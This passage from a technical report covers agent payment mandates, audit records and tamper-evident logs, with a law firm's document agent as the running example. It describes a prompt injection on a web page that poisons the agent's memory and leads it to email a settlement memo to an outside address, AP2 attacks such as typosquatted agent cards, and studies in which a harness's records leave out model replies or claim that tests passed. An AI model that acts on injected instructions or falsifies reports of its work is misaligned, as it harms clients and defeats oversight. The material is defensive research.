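The firm can use this method only for tools that run on its own machines. It also doesn't stop a tool from returning false text or a prompt injection, so the firm should still treat a signed tool's output as untrusted.

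### Signed mandates for payments

When a purchase goes wrong, the buyer, the merchant and the payment companies each need evidence that doesn't come from one of the others. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it in the form of mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works in the April 2026 version if the user is present:

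1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the finished checkout.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies. Both contain the same hash of the signed checkout.
3. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows the mandates to the user. After the user approves them, the system signs them with the user's own credential or with a key held by a trusted agent provider.
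4. A credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, then has its payment processor collect the money. The merchant and the payment side issue receipts.

If anyone changes the price after step 1, the hashes no longer match. The mandates therefore prove that the merchant and the payment companies are dealing with the same checkout, and that an authorised key approved it. If that key belongs to the agent provider, the merchant must also trust that the provider asked the user.

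A user who will be away signs open mandates instead. These set limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees, and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the mandates for the actual purchase without another signature from the user, and the merchant and credential provider check those mandates against the limits.

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high-risk, and covered those eight in five demonstrations. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 with no payee. A model that is supposed to flag such differences raises no warning because an earlier update had loosened its instructions. The user approves an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on payees. The merchant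 then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

The proposed remedy is to use ordinary code to compare the mandate with the user's stated limit, and to display the exact maximum and any missing restriction on a screen. The comparison is the same kind of check that a monitor makes on a tool call.

Another demonstration exploits an unsigned field. In Google's reference software, the shopping agent fills in the risk information that accompanies a Payment Mandate. A fraudster with a stolen card can run their own agent, report a low risk, and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skip it. Putting the field inside the signed mandate isn't enough if the fraudster's agent can still choose its contents, so the researchers also require the information to come from an authorised source.

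Aviv and colleagues didn't test the cryptography, because they assumed that attackers can't forge signatures and that the software follows AP2's rules. They used their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be in real shops.

### Agents at other organisations

A shopping agent has to find the merchant's agent before it can buy anything. AP2 handles this with the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), in which each agent publishes an AgentCard listing its identity, address and capabilities. Aviv and colleagues describe these cards as "unsigned by spec", so someone could alter one at its source, in transit, or in a stored copy.

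In the demonstration, an attacker answers the shopping agent's search before the real merchant does. The web address on the attacker's card differs from the official one only by a digit 1 in place of a letter l. The agent compares addresses loosely, so it accepts the card. The attacker's system supports only the first version of AP2, so the purchase loses the replay protection that the newer version added. The later signature checks still pass. The agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match with a stored address or a signed card, and stopping the purchase otherwise.

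A signed card proves that the holder of a key published the address and capabilities on it, but not that the agent is honest or that whoever makes a given request is entitled to make it. In another demonstration, a payments platform's agents share one set of tools. A competing merchant registers a tool with a name similar to that of the official price-quote tool, and learns live transaction numbers from the requests it receives. The merchant then uses one of those numbers to call tools reserved for the credential provider. The provider accepts the call because it arrives over a legitimate merchant's connection. Preventing this would require each call to carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction.

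The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet fully solve this problem. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) listed agent identity among the topics that had become priorities. MCP's detailed plan includes workload identity federation, in which one organisation's systems accept proof of identity from another's, and token exchange, in which software trades one access token for another. At the law firm, these could let outside counsel's system recognise a request from the firm's agent without a shared password. Counsel would still need a policy on what that agent may request.

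### Model files and the machines that run them

A firm that downloads a model can check it as it would a tool, by comparing the file's hash with one that the publisher signed. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) lists altered weights and malicious adapters among the threats that such checks are meant to address. Adapters are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, and the firm has to check them too because the main file can still have the right hash when an adapter is malicious.

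The signature shows that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the flawed model will still have a valid signature.

A firm that rents a model over the internet never receives the model file, so it cannot check the file directly. The nearest substitute is hardware attestation. A processor loads software into a protected area of memory, computes a hash of it, and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The firm then compares the hash with the expected one. This can identify the serving code, the model weights or a monitor, depending on what the operator includes in the hash.

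The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, describes a version called Confidential MCP that puts the policy check in the protected area and produces a signed record of each tool call. This could assure outside counsel that the firm's monitor ran the code the firm says it ran. It doesn't prove that the policy is right, and a tool outside the protected area could still be malicious.

The hardware can also fail. The foundation notes that its design assumes a remote attacker or a dishonest administrator, not somebody with physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory and extracted attestation keys from fully patched systems that use AMD's and Intel's protection. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about what a machine is running. A company that hosts models has physical access to its own machines,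 so its customers still have to trust it not to carry out such an attack.

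## What should the system record?

Signed grants and authenticated tools make a bad email less likely. When one goes out anyway, somebody has to work out what the agent did, on whose authority, and which input led it to act. A log of tool calls usually records what the agent did, but it contains much less about authority and almost nothing about causes.

On 6 March, the law firm's agent sent an email to a press address. The agent's log records the tool, the recipient, the attachment's hash and a click under the name Alvarez, but not what the agent had read beforehand. If someone had used an exhibit to plant the press address in the agent's memory a week earlier, the log entry would be the same.

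Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker couldn't apply a rule such as "approval before sending" and had to flag risky types of action instead. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. A better model might get more out of the same logs, but it couldn't recover approvals that were never logged. A draft submitted to the IETF similarly argues that audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently showing delegation, the user's intent or changes in authorisation.

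### Eight transfers of state

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every movement of information through the harness. They distinguish four stores. The working context is the prompt and the data that the model's server caches while processing it. The session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or a mailbox. The harness keeps approvals and the audit log separately, where the agent can't change them.

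Information moves between these stores, or to another agent, in eight ways.

| Transfer | What happens | What can go wrong | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A web page or tool result enters the prompt | It contains injected instructions | Source, trust label, hash, and the call that fetched it |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | No control enforces a written rule | Hashes of everything loaded, and the control behind each rule |
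| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | A user's restriction disappears | Restrictions kept and dropped, and a pointer to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | It saves injected text | Source, trust label and writer |
| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | Limits on a source's authority disappear | Source entries, authority label and cancelled entries |
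| Action | A tool changes something outside | Nobody authorised the change | Arguments, approval, number of uses and source of the inputs |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Part of the later state survives | Identifiers of each restored copy, and effects already carried out |
| Delegation | Another agent receives a task | Errors and excess rights spread | Task, labels, rights passed on and result |

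A tool-call log covers only the action row, plus whatever it happens to keep of the results.

Shah and Kathrotia group the failures into three kinds, one of which is a transfer that admits unchecked content. In one attack they cite, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. Unchecked content also includes rules that the harness loads but doesn't enforce. In a study of instruction files for Anthropic's coding agent, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

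A transfer can also lose information while rewriting it. On one test suite, compaction kept only 17% of the restrictions users had set, on average. Extracting the restrictions in a separate pass preserved most of them. Merging memories causes a related problem called authority collapse. At the law firm, "opposing counsel says we may share the memo" could become "we may share the memo". This loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

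Finally, a transfer may restore only part of an earlier state. To save time, a model's server may cache intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the harness deletes a message from the prompt but the server keeps those results, the deleted message can still influence the model. In tests on seven families of open-weight models, leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between turns, since a cache that matches the exact text of the prompt wouldn't reuse results from the deleted message.

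### The fields of the common record

All eight transfers use one record format, with six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the step and session, the time, and the hash of the previous record
2. the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, the approval or permission in force, and how many times the agent has used that approval
3. the identifier, hash and labels of each input
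4. the identifier, hash and labels of each output, with pointers to the full text
5. the checks that ran, their results, and the restrictions and obligations still in force
6. for actions and rollbacks, the saved copies of the files, transcript and memory, tied to the server's cache and session

If a commercial model provider hides its cache, the harness records that in the sixth group.

Harness code has to write the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness also has to attach the source label when a tool returns its result. In the replay study, attackers who planted a single line about the text's origin could defeat a naive check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it stopped this attack.

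Most checks on these records are simple comparisons that ordinary code can make, such as confirming that a case number survived compaction or that a delegated agent received no extra rights. Checking whether a summary preserves the meaning of "don't send this to anyone online" is harder and requires a model. An injection could manipulate that model too, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the user's restrictions before any untrusted text enters the prompt. A model then looks for each restriction in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The harness logs the checking model's prompt and answer so an auditor can review the judgement later.

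The design assumes that the harness and the audit store are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a compromised harness or an operator who rewrites the store. Outsiders therefore need further evidence that the records are unaltered. Shah and Kathrotia also leave two attacks open: steering the agent onto a route that the harness doesn't log, and flooding the log with events.

Even an accurate record can't fully identify a cause. The third group of fields lists what was in the prompt when the model chose an action, but not which part influenced the choice. If the prompt contained forty documents, any of them could have done so. The trust labels and the content of the email will often help the investigator narrow them down, but that takes judgement. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian make the general point in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) that an audit trail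 can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### From a web page to a prohibited email

Shah and Kathrotia trace a five-step failure through their records. At the law firm, it might happen like this:

1. On Monday, a lawyer asks the agent to research the opposing company and tells it never to send case papers to an address it finds online. A page on the company's website contains a hidden instruction to send all settlement papers to a certain address.
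2. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary leaves out the lawyer's restriction.
3. The agent saves the address to memory as the right one for settlement papers.
4. A week later, in a new session, the harness loads that memory, and the agent emails the settlement memo to the address.
5. The firm notices and restores the agent's files to an earlier state, but the model's server keeps its cached data from the session.

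A tool-call log might show that the agent fetched a page on one Monday and sent an email on the next, with nothing to connect them. Under the common format, the record of the email might look like this:

```
transfer:      action, step 6 of session 88
time:          16 March, 09:14:07
previous:      record with hash 03fa...
acting:        document agent, for Alvarez
approval:      none
inputs:        memory m-31, hash 7be0..., untrusted
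output:        email e-52, hash c41d..., full text in store
checks:        send tool available: yes (ordinary code)
restrictions:  none in force
saved state:   files f-12, memory v-9, server cache c-77
```

The investigator can work backwards from here. The record for memory m-31 identifies the web page as the memory's source. The compaction record from the same session lists the lawyer's restriction as dropped. The rollback record shows that the firm restored the files without giving the server a fresh cache, so the next session may not be clean either.

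The monitor could have used the same fields to stop the email, because the memory was labeled untrusted and the call had no approval. A policy could have blocked the call for either reason. Shah and Kathrotia argue for keeping one set of records for both prevention and investigation, since controls on permissions and information flow need much the same data as an investigator does.

### The test on 240 runs

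Shah and Kathrotia built the eight recording components in Python and tested them on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless. They inserted a fault into each of the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- an injection with a forged source
- a restriction lost in compaction
- authority collapse in memory
- reuse of an approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left cached data on the server
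- a delegated agent that exceeded its rights or received tainted data

They compared their records with a log of only tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
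| Transfer records, ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry traces contain no lasting record of approvals, so the test flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. With transfer records, ordinary code missed only the runs in which compaction lost a restriction that had no fixed identifier, such as a case number, for the code to match. Adding model checks cut missed runs from ten to two.

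The test shows that the extra fields contain enough information to find these six kinds of fault. It provides little evidence of how often the design would catch failures in practice, because the same two researchers designed the records, built the software and chose the faults, and the faults closely match the fields. For example, a log with no field for the server's cache can't reveal leftover data in that cache, however good it is otherwise. The test also doesn't show how common such faults are or what else goes wrong.

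Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see how much each contributes. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons before and after rewriting. These drops equal 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to the 118 runs solved with the full records. This suggests that each fault depended on exactly one group of fields. If so, the links look most important mainly because three of the six kinds of fault required them, and the ranking would change with a different mix of faults.

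### What recording costs

The records in the test averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records. A company with a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. These figures exclude the full text of documents and transcripts, which the records only point to.

Writing a record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 82 microseconds for compaction, where the software compares identifiers before and after. A thousand transfers spread evenly over the eight types would add roughly 25 milliseconds, which no user would notice. Inspecting content is slower: Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that scans each tool call before it runs and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Checking whether a restriction survived compaction takes another model call.

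Agents that operate a screen produce the largest records. The harness has to keep the original screenshots because a web page can change and the earlier version can't be fetched again. Screenshots for a thousand transfers can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. The harness should also record which element the agent clicked and link that click to the screenshot the agent had just seen.

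A firm can introduce the records gradually. Shah and Kathrotia would start with tool calls and their approvals, then add source labels, then records of compaction and memory merging, and finally the links between rollbacks and the server's cache.

### Records from outside a run

Some causes lie outside the run. Suppose that in February someone at the law firm relaxed the rule on email recipients for an urgent filing, and nobody restored it. The record of the March email would correctly show that the call passed its checks. To find the mistake, the investigator needs to know when the rule changed, who approved the change, and how long it was supposed to last.

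Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer who followed its advice learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income. The bank has to find out which version of the model answered customers that day, with which prompt template and settings, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

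Their remedy is a single trail covering the system's whole life. It starts with the choice of a base model and continues through training data, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and incidents. Existing software reports technical events automatically, such as a new model version or a changed prompt template. People enter three kinds of decision:

- an approval, for example to deploy a version or extend it to more users
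- a waiver, which permits a departure from the normal controls within a stated scope or period
- an attestation, which is a formal statement about something such as licensing or the completeness of an evaluation

The record of each decision includes its owner, the reason for it, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. At the law firm, the relaxed email rule would appear as a waiver with an owner and an end date. A search for expired waivers could have found it before the email went out.

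Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program acting, the type of event, free-form details, hashes linking it to the previous event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An organisation can add stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. The core has no field for a single session or for the version of a monitor's policy. To connect this trail to Shah and Kathrotia's records, a firm would have to add both fields or match events by deployment and time, which becomes unreliable if two policy versions are active at once.

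Zhao points to a similar gap in official guidance. A July 2026 NIST draft on documenting AI covers datasets and models but leaves entire systems to future work, so its templates have no defined place for approval steps or the rules that determine whether an action may run.

A law firm that rents its model also depends on the provider's records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider unwilling to share its logs could publish signed references to particular events, with the model version and the relevant hashes. The firm could then confirm the date of a model update without seeing any of the provider's training data.

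Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the trail fits into common development tools. They didn't test whether investigators reach better conclusions with it, and they leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use such records to future research.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety-related parts of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The firm's document agent probably doesn't qualify, because Annex III's entry on justice concerns systems that courts and similar bodies use to decide cases. An agent that the firm used to screen job applicants probably would qualify.

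Three articles matter here, as adopted in 2024:

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the system itself | must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name | must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | deployers, who use the system | must do the same with the logs under their control |

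The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A firm that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

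Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. It lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. For other systems, it doesn't state whether a log must include the recipient of an email or the source of an instruction. Zhao objects that a system can satisfy the article and still lack the record needed to check a particular claim about the system.

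Six months may also be too short for an agent with a memory. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the relevant part of a transcript for as long as any memory derived from it exists. If the agent saves an address in January and uses it in November, a firm that deletes transcripts after six months can no longer find out where the address came from.

### Logging standards and their current status

Two technical standards are meant to specify the details. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed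 to meet the requirements it covers.

According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what logs must contain for monitoring after release. It refers to the international standard for further guidance. Since both documents tie logging to risk management, two companies could follow them and still record different events.

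Neither standard was final at its last recorded stage. In June, Smith (2026, *Two standards, one architecture*) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for public enquiry. Zhao found that the international standard was still at the final-draft stage in September, in a step that began on 28 August, and that the European one was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

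The draft on agent authorisation that calls for user confirmations to be tied to a grant has its own logging rules. The July version, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), says that audit records must show when someone has tampered with them. It lists seven minimum contents:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
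- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, with its cause

This list omits an action's arguments. A log that meets the minimum could show that the document agent, acting for Alvarez, asked to send an email at 15:40 and received permission, but the entry would look the same whether the email went to outside counsel or to a newspaper. Zhao found the same gap in the September version, which has replaced this one, and notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, does recommend logging arguments in its guidance. The list also omits the inputs behind an action, so it doesn't help to trace an injection.

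The draft leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Its requirements apply only to people who choose to implement it.

### Sensitive material in the log

A detailed audit log can become one of the most sensitive files in the firm. If it contained the full text of every prompt, anyone with access to the log could read the settlement memo and all the other clients' papers the agent had opened.

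Shah and Kathrotia therefore separate the records from the text. The records contain identifiers, labels and hashes, while the text needed for a review is kept in an encrypted or access-controlled store. This separation also helps the firm erase personal data without damaging the chain of records. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using a secret key to hash fixed identifiers. An ordinary hash of an email address offers little protection, because someone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

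A keyed hash can show that two emails went to the same address, but not whether that address belongs to a journalist. An investigator who needs to know has to open the protected store, and some policy checks also need the actual arguments. Screenshots are harder to handle because a hash can't replace an image that someone has to look at. The harness can save only the relevant part of the screen, or black out personal details before saving the image.

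Passwords and access tokens don't belong in the log. Anyone who reads the log may be able to use a complete token that is still valid. The IETF draft advises services to record a token's identifier or hash instead.

The firm also has to decide who may read the protected text. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to record each export from it, so that a later reviewer can see who looked at which evidence. They also warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. A record of every request Alvarez types could easily be used to measure how hard Alvarez works.

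Access can also require more than one party. Shah and Kathrotia describe a Chinese national identity system for agents that splits the link between an agent and its owner across two public agencies, so identifying the owner requires separate legal orders to both. A law firm could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving the IT team the records and a partner the key to the text.

A separate copy of events at the mail gateway is a second place from which information can leak. Zhao recommends limiting that copy to the fields needed to decide whether an action met the policy. For the firm's rule on attachments, the gateway would need to record the sender, the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and an identifier that matches the email to its grant. It wouldn't need the email's text unless the firm also required a person to approve the text.

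## How can an outsider trust the log?

Suppose a client sues the law firm over the email that went to the press address, and the client's expert asks for the agent's log. Somebody at the firm could have edited the log after the email went out, or the harness could have recorded events incorrectly. Hash chains and anchors can expose later edits. To check whether the original entries were accurate, the expert needs a record that the harness didn't write.

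### A three-entry chain with one edit

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

where H is a hash function, i is the entry's number, ‖ joins the parts and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, builds its log in this way. Suppose the firm's log of the press email has three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

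```
1  read the client folder             5b1e
2  emailed the file to the press      c09a
3  reported the task as finished      77d2
```

An employee changes entry 2 to "emailed the file to outside counsel". The expert recomputes the hashes from the start and gets 5b1e, 8f40 and e613. These all match the log only if the employee also updated the stored hashes to fit the changed entry.

| What the employee changes | Hashes in the log | Mismatches |
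|---|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | 5b1e, c09a, 77d2 | entries 2 and 3 |
| The text and hash of entry 2 | 5b1e, 8f40, 77d2 | entry 3 |
| The text of entry 2 and the hashes of entries 2 and 3 | 5b1e, 8f40, e613 | none |

Anyone who can write to the whole log can make the changes in the last row, because computing a plain hash requires no secret. Recomputing the hashes takes a computer a moment, even if thousands of entries follow the edit. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it.

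Adding a secret key to the hash stops people who can write to the log but don't have the key from forging entries. It doesn't help the client's expert, because the firm has the key.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain of one entry, and nothing in it shows that the log was ever longer.

### Anchors and the time between them

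The remedy is for somebody the firm doesn't control to hold a copy of the latest hash, ideally with the number of entries. This copy is called an anchor. If the firm had deposited "77d2, three entries" with an independent timestamping service that evening, neither the rebuilt chain nor the shortened one would match it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves, for a log of robot actions, that anyone who changes, inserts, deletes or reorders anchored entries without changing the final hash must have found two different inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair is infeasible with a sound hash function.

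An anchor protects only the entries written before it. If the firm anchors its log at midnight and the email goes out at 15:40, the employee has more than eight hours to rebuild the afternoon's entries, and the midnight anchor would then cover the false version. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk system anchor its log after every privileged action, while a low-risk simulator could do so once per mission.

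The firm also has to choose who holds the anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several options. Write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a timestamping service or a transparency log cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, is the only one of these options that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust.

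*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a checking program that reports separately whether the chain is consistent, whether its last hash matches the anchor, and whether the log accounts for every attempt that the run's receipt lists. Separate results help because failures can have different causes. For example, a half-written last line suggests that the run was interrupted, not that somebody edited the log.

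A matching anchor shows that the log existed in this form when the firm lodged the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a match doesn't automatically prove who wrote the entries, whether anyone authorised the actions, or whether the entries are true.

### Merkle trees and the Agent Flight Recorder

To check one entry against the end of a plain chain, the expert needs every later entry too, and some of those may concern other clients. A Merkle tree, the structure that Jamshidi and colleagues use for their log of tool requests, avoids this. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the single hash at the top, called the root, is

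root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the firm gives the expert that entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a ‖ b). The expert hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the final value with the anchored root. The other three entries stay private. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. A similar proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

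The Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain:

1. For each action, it stores the full content separately and writes a short record that contains the content's hash.
2. It links these records in a hash chain.
3. After a set number of events, 100 in the main tests, it closes the batch and computes a Merkle root Mₜ.
4. It combines that root with the value for the previous batch, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.
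5. It publishes the 32-byte value Rₜ on a public blockchain, with a link to the previous one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. The checking program raised no false alarms, and the table shows how often it detected each kind of tampering as the researchers added layers.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchors |
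|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No later entry contained the last entry's hash, so checking the hash chain did not reveal changes to that entry. Checking the Merkle trees did, because the recorder had already included the entry in a root.

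We can learn little from these percentages about a determined operator. The chain reached 90% only because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes. A fully rebuilt chain would have passed, and an operator could rebuild the Merkle trees in the same way. The bottom row, where each history is internally consistent, is closest to the law firm's case, and only the anchors helped there.

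Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background. The cost of anchoring depends on how much recent history the firm is willing to risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this cost for 100,000 events at one per second, from fees measured on a test network and from assumed prices.

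| Events per anchor | History at risk | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper linked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An operator who wants more time to alter the log could publish anchors late, so an outsider has to watch for delays. The firm also has to keep the log's content, because if it loses or withholds the files, the blockchain shows only that a log existed.

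### Erasing personal data while the chain still verifies

A former client may have a legal right to make the firm delete personal data, but deleting an entry would break the chain. In aiAuthZ, each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, while the encrypted content is stored outside the hashed part. To erase the content, the gateway clears the encrypted copy, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction, so no entry is removed and every hash still matches.

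The remaining entry still shows that a decision was made and what it was. If the deleted content was short, someone could also recover it by hashing guesses until one matches the digest, as with a hashed email address, unless the firm used a keyed hash and destroyed the key along with the content.

The Agent Flight Recorder erases content by destroying encryption keys. It derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. During an audit, the firm can therefore disclose three events out of a thousand by handing over only those events' keys. Destroying an event's key isn't enough to erase the event's content, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. Under the published formula, the master secret can regenerate the batch key too, so the firm would also have to replace that secret or change how it protects the batch keys.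 Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this method satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

In *Bounded Loops*, the hash covers each stored line in full, so redacting a line later would break the chain. The software therefore has to remove sensitive text before it writes the line.

### A false record with a valid chain

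The safeguards described so far protect entries after the harness has written them. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider can tell if the entries were true and complete when they were written. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove that conduct.

An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, one of them with a checksum. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no record that an outsider could check independently. The sample excluded products without public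 source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it correctly covered whatever the harness wrote. An anchor wouldn't have helped, and Zhao proves more generally that no seal on an operator's own entries can show that nothing is missing.

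Records can also be misleading without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and asks for just one, but its record omits both the reply and the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked at least one tool call that the model had made, usually for this reason. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that looked as complete as the others but would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

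### What a careful reader notices

An experienced reader might spot a false record anyway. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and gave the records to three language models. The models identified the fault the agent was fixing in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

The readers were much worse at noticing alterations. The researchers removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Each reader then judged records one at a time.

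| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall because it caught about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini caught more but also flagged two in five genuine records. The researchers tuned the alterations against Claude Sonnet 5, so clumsier tampering might be easier to spot.

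The models had particular trouble noticing missing entries. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged faithful records more often than incomplete ones. Both models were better at detecting the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

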